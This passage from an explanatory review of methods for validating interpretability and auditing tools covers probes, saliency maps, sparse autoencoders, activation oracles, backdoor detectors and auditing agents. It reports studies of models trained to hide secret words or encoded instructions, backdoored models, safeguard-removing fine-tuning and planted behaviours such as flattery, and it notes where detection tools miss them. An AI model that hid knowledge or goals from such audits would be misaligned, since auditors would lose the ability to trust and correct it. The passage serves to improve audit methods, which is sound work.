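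Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

The random labels have to follow whatever grouping the probe could exploit. Suppose an auditor builds a lie detector from 100 scenarios, half of which instruct the model to lie, and collects 20 answers per scenario. The probe trains on 15 answers from each scenario and gets 95% of the remaining answers right. The auditor then flips a coin for each scenario and gives all 20 of its answers the resulting label. If a control probe trained on these labels reaches 88% accuracy, selectivity (the gap between the two accuracies) is only 7 points,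 and the original probe may mostly be recognising scenarios. Flipping a coin for each answer would hide this problem, because the labels would have no pattern to learn. The control probe would then get about 50% on new answers, and selectivity would be 45 points.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses shuffled labels to test probes that separate successful from failed hidden states (activations). Success rates vary with a state's position, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have used more than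 position.

Selectivity has drawn criticism too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the probe's best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise, so no selectivity score can serve as a general pass mark.

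High selectivity rules out memorisation, but the probe may still have learned a real pattern other than the target property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore overstates the case when it says that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. Suppose that all the lies in the auditor's scenarios concern money and all the honest answers concern the weather. A probe that detects the topic would score well on new scenarios, while one trained on random labels would score about 50%, so selectivity would be high even though the probe doesn't detect lying.

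### Random weights and saliency maps

Another approach is to scramble the model itself. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) with image classifiers, where saliency maps were mainly used at the time. They computed a map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers in stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each stage, they recomputed the map and compared it with the original.

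They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the labels of its training images, but it does no better than chance on new images because there is nothing general to learn. A map that explains how a network diagnoses CT scans should change if the network is instead trained on random diagnoses.

Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model. An edge map of a bird looks like a good explanation of why a network recognised a bird, because people expect to see the bird's outline. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests.

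Integrated Gradients was harder to classify. When the comparison took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once. Someone judging by eye would have missed this change, because the bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling. The method involves multiplying the image by a measure of the network's sensitivity, so the image shows through even when that measure is random.

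The test's result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed. In a picture with one object, an edge detector and a good explanation may highlight the same pixels, which makes it hard to show that any method depends on the model. Failing the 2018 test is therefore strong evidence against using a method on similar images, but weaker evidence against the method in general.

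### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a random-weight test on sparse autoencoders. For each of several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained autoencoders on the activations of the trained model and of several versions with random weights. As a further control, they fed the trained model random noise instead of a consistent representation of each token.

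They then scored how easy the latents were to describe. Llama 3.1 70B read passages on which a latent was active and wrote a description of what they had in common. It then judged which highlighted tokens in other passages fitted the description. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean the description was no help.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The noise control scored close to 0.5, which shows that the test can give a low score when there is nothing to describe. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, so the failure doesn't occur in every model.

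However, most latents in the random networks responded to just one or a few distinct tokens at every layer, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract concepts. A latent that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is very easy to describe, so its description score is at least as high as that of a latent for something like sarcasm.

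*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which latents are active, and a decoder, which stores each latent's direction. One baseline fixed the encoder at random values, and another did the same to the decoder. A third, called "soft-frozen", let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B and autoencoders with 73,728 latents.

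| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reconstructed activations (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a few latents identify known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How precisely edits to latents change facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. In one experiment, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, so that they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real models, all four autoencoder designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly common ones, and the best recovered 43%. An auditor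 looking for a rare behaviour would therefore need the directions that an autoencoder is most likely to miss.

The baselines are less random than they may sound, though. If the decoder is fixed, the encoder still learns, and vice versa. The soft-frozen baseline requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction originally at right angles to it. Two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so soft-frozen latents can learn a lot. All the baselines use the activations of a trained model, and even a random set of directions can pick up some of the information there.

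Comparison with a random network tests whether a score reflects what the language model has learned, and comparison with a frozen autoencoder tests whether it reflects what the autoencoder has learned. An auditor who wants to cite a latent as evidence needs the score to reflect both.

### Structure that a random network inherits

A defender of these tools could reply that a random network's activations still carry information about its input. The weights are random but fixed, so the network turns the same word into similar activations each time. Most words are rare, and each usually has a fairly stable meaning, so text already has the kind of structure that a sparse autoencoder is designed to extract. An autoencoder that finds a "Tuesday" latent in a random network has therefore found a real pattern in the text.

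Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and show with small simulations that it is plausible. They also mention an earlier chess study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because its useful concepts often correspond to individual words, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork may not appear as a rare, separate item in the input. Adebayo and colleagues similarly note that random networks can be useful for image tasks such as removing noise, so an explanation that ignores the learned weights might still be informative about the network's design.

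The objection is valid but limited. Suppose 80 of 100 latents are easy to describe in both a trained model and a random one. In the random model, all 80 might stand for single words, while in the trained one 30 stand for single words and 50 for abstract concepts. The equal totals wouldn't make those 50 latents any less real, but they would show that the total can't distinguish learned concepts from words. The auditor would need another measure, such as how many different tokens each latent responds to.

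But auditors look inside a model to learn things that the input text doesn't reveal, such as whether the model recognises a request as dangerous or is hiding what it knows. If a latent shows only that a prompt mentions explosives, a keyword search could do the same job. A score that a random network can match is no evidence that a tool reveals anything more than the text does, even if the structure behind the score is real.

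A large gap between a tool's outputs on trained and random networks also does not prove that the outputs are correct. A tool that only reported the average size of the activations might give very different figures for the two networks without explaining either. The random-weight test can show that a result depends on the weights, but the auditor needs other evidence that the tool's interpretation is correct.

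### Text-only baselines for verbalisers

Verbalisers, which describe activations in words, are more exposed to this problem because they are language models themselves. A verbaliser might infer the original text from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge. If the text mentions the United States and the question is about currency, an answer of "the dollar" doesn't show what the target model knows.

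*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two verbalisers. Patchscopes inserts a target model's activation into a second model, usually a copy of the target, and prompts that model to describe it. LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) first trains the second model to answer questions about activations. In the text-only baseline, an ordinary copy of the model received the original text and the question but no activations. The figures below are average accuracies on six kinds of factual question that earlier papers used to test verbalisers.

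| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither verbaliser beat the baseline on average, so these questions can't show whether a verbaliser reveals anything beyond the text. To test whether the activations contained enough information to recover the text, the researchers trained another model to reconstruct a prompt from its activations. They passed the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model, which also averaged 0.64 on the six tasks. Reconstruction from a single activation was less successful and matched Patchscopes on about half the tasks.

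The researchers then trained the target model on biographies of invented people, so that no other model would have the facts. Each person had a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In the original set, the attributes matched stereotypes about the names, and LIT named the correct country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a target on the result, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalisers' answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones, even though this target had not been trained on the originals, so the answers were apparently based on the names. In a third set, with fantasy names and attributes, both verbalisers scored zero on every question.

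Finally, the researchers trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on the fantasy facts. The target should therefore have contained no answers for a faithful verbaliser to read, yet LIT got between 12% and 45% of answers right, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes got between 24% and 50%. Some of this could be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes counts as correct if any of its several outputs contains the answer. But LIT averaged 24% across the six attributes when the target had learned the facts and 27% when it hadn't. If the two tests are comparable, whether the target had learned the facts made no visible difference.

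The low scores on shuffled and fantasy facts don't prove that the verbalisers missed information in the target model's activations. The target may be able to state a fact without representing it clearly in the activations for a person's name. On the fantasy facts, a linear probe trained directly on the target's activations was right only about 25% of the time. The experiments also all used models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly simple factual questions.

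### What activation oracles recover

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) responded to an earlier version of these criticisms. Its oracle is a copy of the target model with extra training. The auditor runs the target on a prompt and saves the target's activations. The oracle then receives a question preceded by placeholder tokens. Code rescales the saved activations and adds them to the oracle's own activations at those tokens, and the oracle answers in ordinary text.

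Earlier versions of this method trained on narrow sets of questions. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, including questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after a passage. They trained the oracle on activations from an ordinary model, then applied it to fine-tuned copies of that model without training it further.

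One test used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a Llama model followed encoded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle scored 59% on this test, compared with 52% for the best earlier internals-based method.

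The secret words are a much better test than the currency questions, because the word was not in the prompt and the oracle had never trained on activations from the altered copies. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, point out that this kind of test has a built-in baseline. Without activations, an oracle would receive the same input for all 20 copies, so it couldn't be right more than 5% of the time. The oracle was right 21% of the time, so it must have gotten some information from the activations.

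Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of the shuffled biographies. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% with an untrained oracle to about 14% with the full training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These figures are low, but the facts may not have been easy to find in the activations. The altered models themselves got over 80% of the open-ended questions right but scored close to chance on yes-or-no versions.

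The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Millicent Li and colleagues show that many earlier tests couldn't distinguish the target's knowledge from the text or the verbaliser's own knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues used tests that can, and found a real but unreliable signal. Their result doesn't validate the earlier tests, and an auditor who asks an oracle a new kind of question still needs to know what it would answer from the text alone.

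A real signal may not be useful in practice either. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle matched or beat the best method that used only the model's text output. That method simply had the model continue a message that began with words like "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues also found that simple prompting worked well for detecting made-up answers, so an oracle may add little there. Their target models had each learned one narrow behaviour, whereas ordinary training changes a model in many ways at once.

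### Blind spots in fine-tuned oracles

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model under audit can make the oracle worse at finding the model's secret. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"), then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The clearest results came from copies that gave helpful hints and were trained only on the secret-word game.

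| Oracle's training activations | Exact word | Word or close association |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| Copies hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Copies hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy tended to miss "leaf" but could still report other words. When one copy was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while the "moon" oracle did the opposite. General damage to the oracle would not produce this pattern.

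A plausible explanation is that the hidden word left a trace in nearly all the training activations but was almost never the answer to a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva found that probes could still detect the word inside the affected oracles. They also found that removing the effect of the extra training from the oracle's layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the correct word. This suggests that the information reached the oracle but that training changed how the oracle turned it into an answer.

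The probes are weaker evidence than the layer test. Probes on the hiding models' own activations identified the secret word almost perfectly, even when the prompt was about something else. But, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge, activations from the same copy appeared in both the training and test data. A probe could therefore learn to recognise each copy and assign it the right word, much as the lie detector recognised scenarios. The same problem could affect the probes inside the oracle.

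The high scores also need a text-only baseline. In one condition, the activations came from the model while it was giving a hint, and the ordinary oracle found the exact word 93% of the time. A language model given only the text of the hint might often guess the word too. This matters less for the comparison in the table, because the hints were the same for every oracle.

The study used one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller when the hiding models had learned to refuse questions about the secret. Still, the finding creates a practical problem, because the oracle that worked best was trained on a version of the model from before it learned the secret. A developer may have such a version, but an outside auditor often won't, and an oracle trained on the finished model could miss information that is always present in that model's internals.

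### How far to trust an oracle's confidence

Activation oracles answer even when they have little information, so an auditor needs a way to tell good answers from guesses. Torrielli and colleagues compared five measures of confidence on the secret-word game, using four oracles and 6,000 samples per method for each oracle. The simplest was to ask the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another was to ask the original question 20 times and count how often the most common answer came up. A third, forced choice, calculated the probability of each of the 20 possible words and picked the most probable one.

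An AUROC of 0.5 here means that the confidence doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones. Torrielli and colleagues' results include:

| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement over 20 answers | Accuracy, forced choice | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 64.6% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 53.3% | 0.94 |
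| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 59.0% | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 55.0% | 0.96 |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle reported 100% confidence in nearly every answer but was right only 21.7% of the time. On Qwen3.6-27B, wrong answers had higher average stated confidence than right ones. Keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence would not improve an auditor's accuracy.

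Agreement over repeated answers was much more informative. With the standard sampling setting, it differed from actual accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the oracle. Forced choice separated right answers from wrong ones even better, and it raised accuracy for every oracle. In most wrong free answers, the oracles used none of the 20 words. They wrote words like "secret", "password" or "yes", even when they gave the right word a higher probability than the other 19.

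Forced choice works only if the auditor can list the possible answers, and an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal can't. In that case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement to decide which answers to check by hand first. Their figures may overstate accuracy in such an audit. For three of the oracles, they chose the layer of the target that gave the most correct answers in tests, and an auditor can't do this without already knowing some secrets.

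Checking whether an oracle's repeated answers agree may not reveal a blind spot. Bersia and Gaintseva found that their affected oracles often remained confident in a wrong word, giving it most of the probability. An oracle in that state could give the same wrong answer 20 times.

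## False alarms and the clean cases that measure them

An activation oracle answers every question, so it would presumably name a secret word even for a model that has no secret. Clean controls measure how often a tool raises false alarms like this. A detection rate means little without these controls, because a tool that flags everything detects 100% of problems.

### Setting a threshold on clean cases

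Many tools give a score instead of a verdict, and the auditor decides how high a score must be to count as a flag. A lower threshold catches more problems but causes more false alarms. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests detectors of fraud by AI agents that spend money, reports that one detector caught 26% of problem cases when allowed to flag 1% of clean ones, 44% when allowed to flag 5% or 10%, and 69% when allowed to flag 20%.

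To fix the false-alarm rate at, say, 5%, an auditor can:

1. run the tool on a set of clean cases and rank them by score
2. set the threshold so that only 5% of them reach it
3. check the false-alarm rate on a fresh set of clean cases
4. run the tool on cases with the problem and report the share that reach the threshold

The third step matters because the threshold partly reflects chance features of the clean cases in the first set. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The researchers set thresholds on 50 clean prompts to give a 5% false-alarm rate. On 50 other clean prompts, the rate was 5.2% to 7.6%, depending on the setting.

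A small clean set also can't show that a tool's false-alarm rate is very low. If this rate is f and the cases are independent, the chance of no false alarms in n clean cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when f is about 3/n, so a tool that raises no false alarms in n clean cases could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3/n. One detector in *Agentic Commerce Bench* raised no false alarms in 80 legitimate cases, which the paper reports as a rate of at most 3.8%. To claim a rate below 1%, the researchers would have needed about 300 clean cases without a false alarm.

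### What makes a clean control fair

A fair clean control resembles the problem cases in everything except the problem. Suppose the auditor in the running case tests the judge on harmless answers about cooking, and it flags 0.2% of them. The same judge might flag 5% of the chatbot's harmless answers about medicines and fireworks, in which case the cooking answers would give a false-alarm rate that is far too low. With cooking answers as the control, a judge that only detected dangerous topics would also seem to detect harm, like the lie detector that only distinguished money from the weather.

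*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a set of clean models that was too narrow. The method looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, and it flags any model that scores higher than every model in the clean set. The researchers had trained the whole clean set with the same recipe. When they trained more clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), two of them scored 5% and 6% above the threshold, apparently because their training recipe was unusual. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes cut the false alarms from two in six clean models to none, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

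Matched controls can also show that a tool's scores carry no useful information. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a published backdoor scanner on 18 models trained to give biased content on certain tasks, without any trigger, and on eight clean controls, including six trained on clean examples of specific tasks. The median score was 0.143 for the altered models and 0.169 for the clean ones, so any threshold low enough to catch half of the altered models would also flag at least half of the clean ones. The scanner looks for triggers and these models had none, so the result shows a limit on its use more than a defect in its design.

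Closely matched controls are usually harder than ordinary cases, so they can overstate how often a tool raises false alarms in everyday use. An auditor therefore needs matched controls to learn what the tool responds to, and a random sample of ordinary clean cases to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

### Trading strategies with one planted flaw

Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, used matched pairs to test how well language models audit code and written descriptions of trading strategies. A backtest estimates how well a strategy would have done on past data. It can look far too good if, for example, the code uses prices that nobody could have known at the time.

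The benchmark has 48 pairs. The two items in each pair describe the same strategy over the same dates in the same style, but one contains one of eight types of planted flaw. Each item comes as code and as prose. The main auditor was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was given three prompts. The open prompt didn't list the types of flaw, the closed prompt did, and the "clean-aware" prompt added that clean items were common.

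| Prompt | Flaws caught in prose | Clean prose flagged | Flaws caught in code | Clean code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 39 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| Closed | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| Clean-aware | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

With the open prompt, the model caught 35 of the 48 flaws in code (73%), but it also raised 45 needless review threads on the 48 clean items. A reviewer who worked through its flags would have found flawed strategies less often than sound ones.

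Most of the false alarms flagged a safeguard. In one, the model reported unrealistic trading costs and cited the line that set a realistic cost. The clean items contained safeguards that a careful researcher would write, and the model seems to have reacted to their topic without checking whether they were correct. Without the matched controls, these false alarms could easily have been mistaken for real findings.

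Ulesov and colleagues also gave the clean-aware prompt to three other models and compared all four on code.

| Model | Flaws caught | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 42 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

Three of the four models have 100% recall, but their false-alarm rates range from 0% to 79%. If a firm audited 1,000 strategies, 50 of them flawed, GPT-4o mini would flag all 50 along with about 750 sound ones, for a precision of 6%. GPT-4.1 mini would raise about 160 false alarms, for a precision of 24%. DeepSeek raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 48 clean items, so the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate reaches 7.4%. At that rate it would raise 70 false alarms and have a precision of 42%.

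Small changes to the prompt also changed the number of false alarms. DeepSeek flagged none of the 48 clean code items when the clean-aware prompt cast it as an "auditor", five when it was a "skeptical reviewer", and six when it was a "risk manager". As a risk manager, it also missed two flaws. A false-alarm rate therefore applies only to the model and prompt it was measured with, and an auditor who rewords the prompt has to measure it again.

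Filtering by confidence would not have solved the problem of false alarms. In audits where a model reported confidence above 0.85, it still flagged 35% of the clean items.

The perfect scores came under favourable conditions. The closed and clean-aware prompts listed exactly the eight types of flaw the researchers had planted, and the clean-aware prompt truthfully said that clean items were common. In practice, an auditor knows neither the full list of possible flaws nor how common clean items are. The items are also synthetic, with six examples of each flaw, and no human reviewers took the test for comparison. These limits mostly make it harder to predict how well the models would do elsewhere, and they don't weaken the finding that recall alone would have ranked GPT-4o mini level with DeepSeek.

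### An auditing agent for fine-tuned models

A false alarm about a trading strategy wastes a reviewer's time, but one about a customer could lead a company to block legitimate work. Some AI providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a malicious customer can use this to remove the model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an agent that audits each fine-tuned model before release. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, can read the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. It then gives a risk score from 0 to 10.

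With each set of tools, the researchers audited eight malicious and five benign fine-tuned models 20 times each, for 160 audits of malicious models and 100 clean audits. They used the clean audits to choose a threshold for each set of tools. The table gives the share of audits of malicious models that the agent flagged at three false-alarm rates.

| Tools | 0% false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
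| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and model queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a fixed safety test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The same two, plus an adaptable safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same two, plus an automatic summary of the data | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| The same two, plus the adaptable test and the summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of the previous row, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

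The main result is 56.2% detection with all the tools at a 1% false-alarm rate, but extra tools did not always help. Letting the agent query the model as well as see the training data lowered detection at all three false-alarm rates. Adding the summary to the adaptable test cut detection at the 1% rate from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding Python raised it to 56.2%.

Egler and colleagues note that having more tools led the agent to give higher scores to malicious models but also to some benign ones. At a strict threshold, a few high scores on clean audits are enough to cancel the benefit. But Python alone is unlikely to explain a change from 4.2% to 56.2%, since the two sets of tools perform almost identically at a 5% false positive rate. The change is more likely to have occurred because the results at 1% depend on very few clean audits.

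With 100 clean audits, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. With all the tools, a threshold of 9 produced one false alarm and caught 56.2% of the malicious audits, which is the headline figure. A threshold of 10 produced no false alarms but caught only 6.2%. If one more clean audit had scored 9, the false-alarm rate at that threshold would have been 2%. Only a threshold of 10 would then have met the 1% limit, and the headline figure would have been 6.2%.

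One false alarm in 100 audits is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, even if the audits are independent. These audits weren't independent, because they covered only five benign models, and an agent that misjudges a model once may well misjudge it again. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same clean audits they used to report the false-alarm rates. A provider that used the agent on thousands of new customers should expect a different rate.

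Even a true false-alarm rate of 1% could be too high. If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is malicious, then 100,000 jobs include 100 malicious ones, of which the agent would catch 56. It would also flag 999 benign jobs, so only about 5% of the jobs it flagged would be malicious.

Combining audits may be more promising than adding tools. In one test, a second agent read the reports of ten separate audits and could investigate further. With only the training data and model queries, it detected 49.4% of malicious models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. Each audit cost about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average, so ten audits would be affordable.

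### Searching among many explanations

An auditor who tests many explanations can raise a false alarm even if each test is sound. Suppose the auditor in the running case checks 50 patterns, such as long requests, requests in French or requests that mention a profession, to find which kinds of request draw harmful answers. If none of the patterns is real, the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The auditor should expect two or three. If the report mentions only the strongest pattern, readers can't tell that it was the best of 50.

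The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard correction. The auditor calculates a p-value for each pattern, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the pattern had nothing to do with the errors. The p-values are then ranked from smallest to largest. For L patterns and a limit of q, the auditor finds the largest rank r for which

p-value at rank r ≤ q × r ÷ L

and reports the first r patterns. With 50 patterns and a limit of 10%, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.002 if it is the only one reported, and a group of five needs its fifth p-value to be at most 0.01. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the average share of false findings among the reported ones below 10%.

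*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes an alternative called JANUS, which uses shuffled labels as decoys. Each pattern labels every test question "yes" or "no", for example by whether the question is long. JANUS measures the gap between the model's error rates on the "yes" and "no" questions. It then shuffles the labels among the questions, keeping the number of each, and measures the gap again. The shuffled labels mean nothing, so any gap they produce is due to chance.

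JANUS compares real patterns with decoys to choose a threshold for the gap. For L patterns and K decoys, it estimates the share of false findings as

(L ÷ K) × decoys above the threshold ÷ patterns above the threshold

and picks the lowest threshold at which this estimate is no more than 10%. Suppose there are 50 patterns and 200 decoys. If 12 patterns and 8 decoys have a gap of at least 15 points, the estimate is 0.25 × 8 ÷ 12, or 17%, which is too high. If 8 patterns and 2 decoys have a gap of at least 20 points, the estimate is about 6%, and those 8 patterns go on to a second check. JANUS reports a pattern only if questions set aside at the start show a gap in the same direction of at least 10 points.

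Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to look up a code in a set of linked tables. The model's error rate was 65% on questions with a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five more, four of which also involved long chains. It then tested 7 patterns on a sample from one public benchmark and 41 on a sample from another, and confirmed none of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with the same 10% limit and second check, gave identical results on all three datasets.

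The set-aside questions are useful because picking the largest gaps tends to exaggerate them. In a separate analysis of one public benchmark, LongBench v2, 20 of 34 patterns had a gap of at least 10 points at first. Only one of those gaps exceeded a stricter decoy threshold, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 on the set-aside questions.

The researchers also measured false alarms directly, by shuffling the model's errors 50,000 times for each audit so that no pattern could be real.

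| Audit | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | False report, JANUS |
|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 1.4% | 8.5% |

Repantis and colleagues report that JANUS did worse every time. Its main weakness is having too few decoys. With only 100 decoys for the 41 LongBench v2 patterns, sometimes none happens to show a large gap, and JANUS then estimates that no findings are false. In another run, raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the rate of false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%.

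JANUS also misses most moderate patterns at these sample sizes. In simulations with one real pattern, it confirmed a gap of 5 points at most 1% of the time, a gap of 10 points less than 4%, and a gap of 15 points between 4% and 10%. Its detection rate reached 80% only when the gap was about 36 points or more. Small samples explain much of this. With 80 questions split evenly between "yes" and "no", chance alone typically shifts the gap by about 11 points. The lack of confirmed patterns on the two public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

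Auditing agents search among explanations too. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an agent investigates models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, and makes ten guesses about each model. The audit succeeds if any guess matches the planted behaviour. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, are natural guesses about any chatbot, so some matches may be luck. An auditor could estimate how many by scoring the guesses about one model against the behaviour planted in another, which would work like shuffling labels.

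### Disputes over how clean a clean case is

An alarm on a clean case is false only if the case is actually clean. Researchers usually know that they didn't plant a problem in it, but it may have had problems already. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove their starting model's existing quirks, so their agent could correctly report a fault and still get no credit. Some false alarms in the study by Egler and colleagues were also partly justified. For example, a benign model fine-tuned on a language with little training data occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful or coherent.

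Mistakes in building the test have the same effect. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave a language-model auditor 74 reports of scientific results that were supposed to be clean. The auditor flagged 12. On closer reading, 8 of the 12 flags were for real defects, such as a unit that contradicted the documentation. The other 4 were based on wrong calculations or a syntax error that didn't exist. The false-alarm rate is 16% if all 74 reports count as clean, but 6% (4 of 66) without the 8 defective ones. Models made all the ratings in the study, so the division into 8 and 4 is uncertain.

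The instructions can also make a clean case look faulty. In another of Dong's experiments, the auditor checked code for single steps of larger scientific problems. When the task description opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because one step didn't solve the whole problem. When the description named only the step, it flagged 36.0% of the same programs. It also caught fewer of the defective programs, 72.8% instead of 87.7%, so part of the improvement may have come from the auditor flagging less overall.

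These cases are a reason to read every flag on a clean control before counting it as false. But this check can only make the tool look better, just like rechecking only the cases where a judge and its reviewers disagree. A researcher who wants that result can find some fault in almost any model. To limit this, auditors can define the problem before the test and mix flags on clean cases with flags on problem cases, so that reviewers don't know which is which. They can also narrow the question. For example, the agent built by Egler and colleagues compares each model with the version before fine-tuning, so faults that were already present shouldn't count.

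An auditor can still raise many false alarms after the errors in a test are fixed. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, tested language models as auditors that look for rule violations in the records of AI trading agents. In the first version of the test, one edit broke two rules but the answer key listed only one, so the scoring penalised auditors for correctly reporting the other. Xue then built a new set of tasks and kept only those where a separate program found exactly the intended violations. DeepSeek V4 Pro still reported violations in 98 of the 100 tasks that had none. In tasks with two violations, it also found both more often than the other model tested.

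## False clean results and planted behaviours

An auditor who reports a clean result has no flagged cases to read and relies on an argument: the tool found nothing, so the model is clean. The argument needs four premises:

1. The test reached the model that people use.
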